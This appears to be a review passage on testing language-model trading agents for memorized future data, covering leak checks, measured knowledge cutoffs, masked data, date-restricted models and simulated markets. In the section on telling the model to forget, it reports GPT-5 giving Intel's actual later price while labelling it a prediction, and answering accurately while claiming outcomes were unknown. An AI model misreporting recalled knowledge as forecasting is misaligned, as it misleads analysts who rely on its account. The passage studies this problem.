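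To look for leaks of future data, Wang replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and checks that nothing the agent saw up to that day changes. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs, 48 leaks in all. The check missed 12 leaks when the chosen days were spaced at fixed fractions of the test period. The agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, and none of the days chosen in 2026 was a decision day. The check caught all 48 leaks after Wang moved it to decision days. But it reuses the model's recorded replies, so it can't detect anything the model remembers from training.

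### Testing only after the cutoff

The simplest way to keep a model from relying on its memory of the test period is to test it only on dates after its training cutoff. This excludes nearly all the historical data. Luna's stated cutoff is in February 2026, so a test that ended in mid-November covered about nine months, and a Sharpe ratio measured over that time has a standard error of about 1.2. Waiting longer is not very practical, since detecting a true Sharpe ratio of 1 with 80% power takes about six years, and developers replace their models much sooner.

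The stated cutoff can also be wrong for this purpose. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public in each month from January 2023 to September 2026. A model answers without any documents, and its accuracy falls when the questions reach months it knows little about. Li and colleagues fit a line to the monthly scores that starts level, slopes down and levels off again. The boundary is the first month on the lower level. They then repeat the procedure on resampled questions to see how far the boundary moves:

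| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | 90% of resampled boundaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 |

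An analyst who trusted the stated cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore test it on some months that its training data partly covered. Luna belongs to the same family and also has a stated cutoff in February, so its correlation of 0.25 after the cutoff may be partly due to memorization. Starting the test in July would be safer, but it would leave only about four and a half months of data and raise the standard error of the Sharpe ratio to about 1.7.

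Stated cutoffs can also be later than necessary. Qian and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on questions about prices and economic data from after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. The model may still remember other information from that period, so treating it as unseen data would be risky.

Li and colleagues also tested whether their boundaries matter for forecasting. Each month, four models sorted 30 assets into groups with high, medium and low expected returns. After the boundary, the models' average IC relative to that of an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, fell by 0.331 in the American market (p = 0.005) and by 0.051 in the Chinese market (not significant).

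The American result is weaker evidence of memory than its p-value alone would indicate. On average, the four models beat the older model by only about 0.05 before their knowledge began to decline, and trailed it by 0.28 after the boundary. Losing their memory could have removed that advantage, but it doesn't explain why they became so much worse than a model whose knowledge ended earlier. The older model may have done better by chance, because for three of the four models the test covered only three months after the boundary.

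The evidence for recall itself is much stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a company's earnings per share within a small margin for 87% of results disclosed before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those disclosed after that point. But when it had to forecast earnings from older information, its errors did not increase significantly more than those of Qwen2.5-72B. As with Luna in 2022, the model could recall outcomes but did not clearly use them in its forecasts.

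### Telling the model to forget

Telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date is easy, but it doesn't stop the model from using what it knows about later events. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and to label each answer as a known outcome or a prediction. When they told it to answer as of the month before, the proportion of answers labelled as known fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Chance accuracy was about 27%.

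In one test, GPT-5 was told that it was 31 December 2020 and asked for Intel's share price at the end of January. It chose the correct price, \$55.51, from four options and labelled it a prediction.

Asking a model which facts are unknown to it, then testing it only on those, is also unreliable. GPT-5 was right about 61% of the facts it had labelled unknown.

### Hiding names and dates

Analysts can instead make the test period harder for the model to recognise. In a blind run of rta-bench-1, Wang replaces ticker symbols with codes and dates with day numbers, rescales every price to start at 100, and masks companies, well-known executives and products in the headlines. Everesteer's disguised futures data rely on the same idea. Disguising the data makes many years of history usable, and comparing blind runs with named ones shows how much the names affect the agent.

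In 43 pairs of named and blind runs, the named run returned 1.3 percentage points more on average. It also had more market exposure in 38 of the pairs. After Wang adjusted for market and style exposure, named runs did not produce more statistically significant results than blind runs.

Disguising the data also removes information that a real trader would have. A model that knows what a company sells may interpret a headline about it better, and a test on disguised data doesn't measure that advantage. The analyst also can't be sure that the disguise works. Even with the shares renamed, a model could recognize 2020 from a market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days and recovers by August.

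### Models trained only on older text

The most direct remedy is to train a separate language model for each test period, using only text that existed before that period. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DATEDGPT* for twelve annual cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and needed about 2,000 hours of computing on a high-end graphics chip. The researchers also used documents from the same period as each model's training text to build the examples that teach it to follow instructions, because examples written by a modern model could contain later knowledge.

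Language models labelled 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. A portfolio bought shares with good headlines and bet against those with bad ones, holding each position for a day. Its Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when a model trained only on earlier text labelled each year's headlines, and 3.65 when the 2024 model labelled the headlines for every year.

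Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge of the future. To test this, they estimate a regression of the form

$$r = \beta_1 s^{old} + \beta_2\,(s^{new} - s^{old}),$$

where $s^{old}$ and $s^{new}$ are the labels from the earlier model and the 2024 model, and $r$ is the next day's return. They find that $\beta_2$ is positive with a t-statistic of 10.65. But collecting terms gives

$$r = (\beta_1-\beta_2)\,s^{old} + \beta_2\,s^{new},$$

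so $\beta_2$ is just the weight on the new label once the regression already includes the old one. Two readers who make different mistakes will each add something to the other's judgement, even if neither has seen the future. A better control would compare two models whose cutoffs both come before the headline.

Such small models are also unlikely to have memorised the next-day moves of individual shares. Qian and colleagues tested the 2014 version on financial facts, and it scored 29% on those up to its cutoff and 25% on later ones, both close to chance. The low scores show that this remedy limits the models' knowledge of everything, not just of the future. Pitinf-Large is far bigger, with over 500 billion parameters, but it is proprietary, so outsiders have to trust the company's account of its training data.

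### Invented futures

A language model cannot have memorized prices from an invented market. In *FORESIGHT-9*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented nine futures that run from July 2026 to the end of 2035 and include crises such as a nuclear escalation, a run on banks and a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. AI agents proposed the scenarios, and a program then generated daily prices for 15 assets. The prices reach chosen levels at the end of each stage and move randomly in between.

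Two agent designs, each with two language models, traded in all nine invented futures, making 36 runs in total. Luo and colleagues also ranked the four combinations by their results on real prices from 2020 to 2026. The median correlation between that ranking and the rankings in the invented futures was −0.8, but ranking four combinations at random would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower one time in six. The agents had also learned their strategies from those real prices, so ordinary overfitting could explain a reversal as easily as the language models' memory of the period.

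Splitting the money equally among the 15 assets and rebalancing every ten trading days beat 31 of the 36 runs. The way the program builds prices probably helped. Prices must hit a fixed target at the end of each stage, so those that stray tend to come back, which rewards selling what has risen and buying what has fallen. Equal weighting without rebalancing beat only three runs and gained 22% on average over the whole period, compared with 70% with rebalancing. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour rebalancing.

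Simulations of future markets can show how an agent behaves in a crisis that wasn't in its training data, but not whether it has found a signal in real markets, because the simulated prices contain only the patterns that the generator puts there. Live trading uses real prices, but the records are short and nobody can repeat the same test on a new model.

### What remains after the controls

Very little skill remained on rta-bench-1. Wang calculated the alpha of 91 runs of six models. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what a run earned from exposure to the whole market and to styles such as growth and momentum. None of the alphas was statistically significant, and the exposures explained 78% of the median run's return. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any model in both 2020 and 2026.

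The typical standard error of alpha in a single run was 7.2% a year, so an agent with a true alpha of 5% would have had only about a one in ten chance of a significant result. The average alpha over all runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 18 combinations of model and period were independent, although they cover only three periods.

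Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random alternatives, compared with an expected 50th for an agent with no skill. Removing the headlines, or giving agents headlines about the wrong company, didn't measurably reduce their returns. All six models had cutoffs after 2022, so memory could have helped them in two of the three periods, which makes the lack of alpha more convincing.

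Yan and colleagues' Sharpe ratio of 3.20, from a model without knowledge of the future, seems to contradict this. Over 11 years it corresponds to a t-statistic of more than 10, so luck is not a plausible explanation. However, their portfolio made an average of 0.73% a day, which is implausibly high for a strategy that could be traded in practice. They don't subtract trading costs or report what time of day the headlines came out. If some came out after the close from which the portfolio's return is measured, the result would include price moves that nobody could have traded on, and training the model on older text would not fix that.

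Wang's data suggest that the two studies could be consistent, because language models may well extract a real signal from news, but one too weak and short-lived for these agents to profit from. Luna's ratings of headlines had a correlation of 0.050 with the next day's returns when Wang matched them by calendar date, and 0.021 when Wang used publication times and the next open. The smaller correlation was still significant (t = 2.5). But the set of highest-rated shares changed so quickly that trading costs of 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have eliminated the profit.

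The signal could be stronger with other stocks, models or setups. Wang cites Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang's finding that GPT's ratings of headlines from after its cutoff predicted later returns, especially for small companies. Wang tested only 56 of the largest American companies, whose prices probably react fastest to news, and chose them from today's list, so all had survived and stayed large. The models were small or mid-sized, and each worked from a single general prompt without tools or private data. Wang did not test GPT-6 Astra, whose measured knowledge boundary of June 2026 left less than six months of unseen prices by the end of November.
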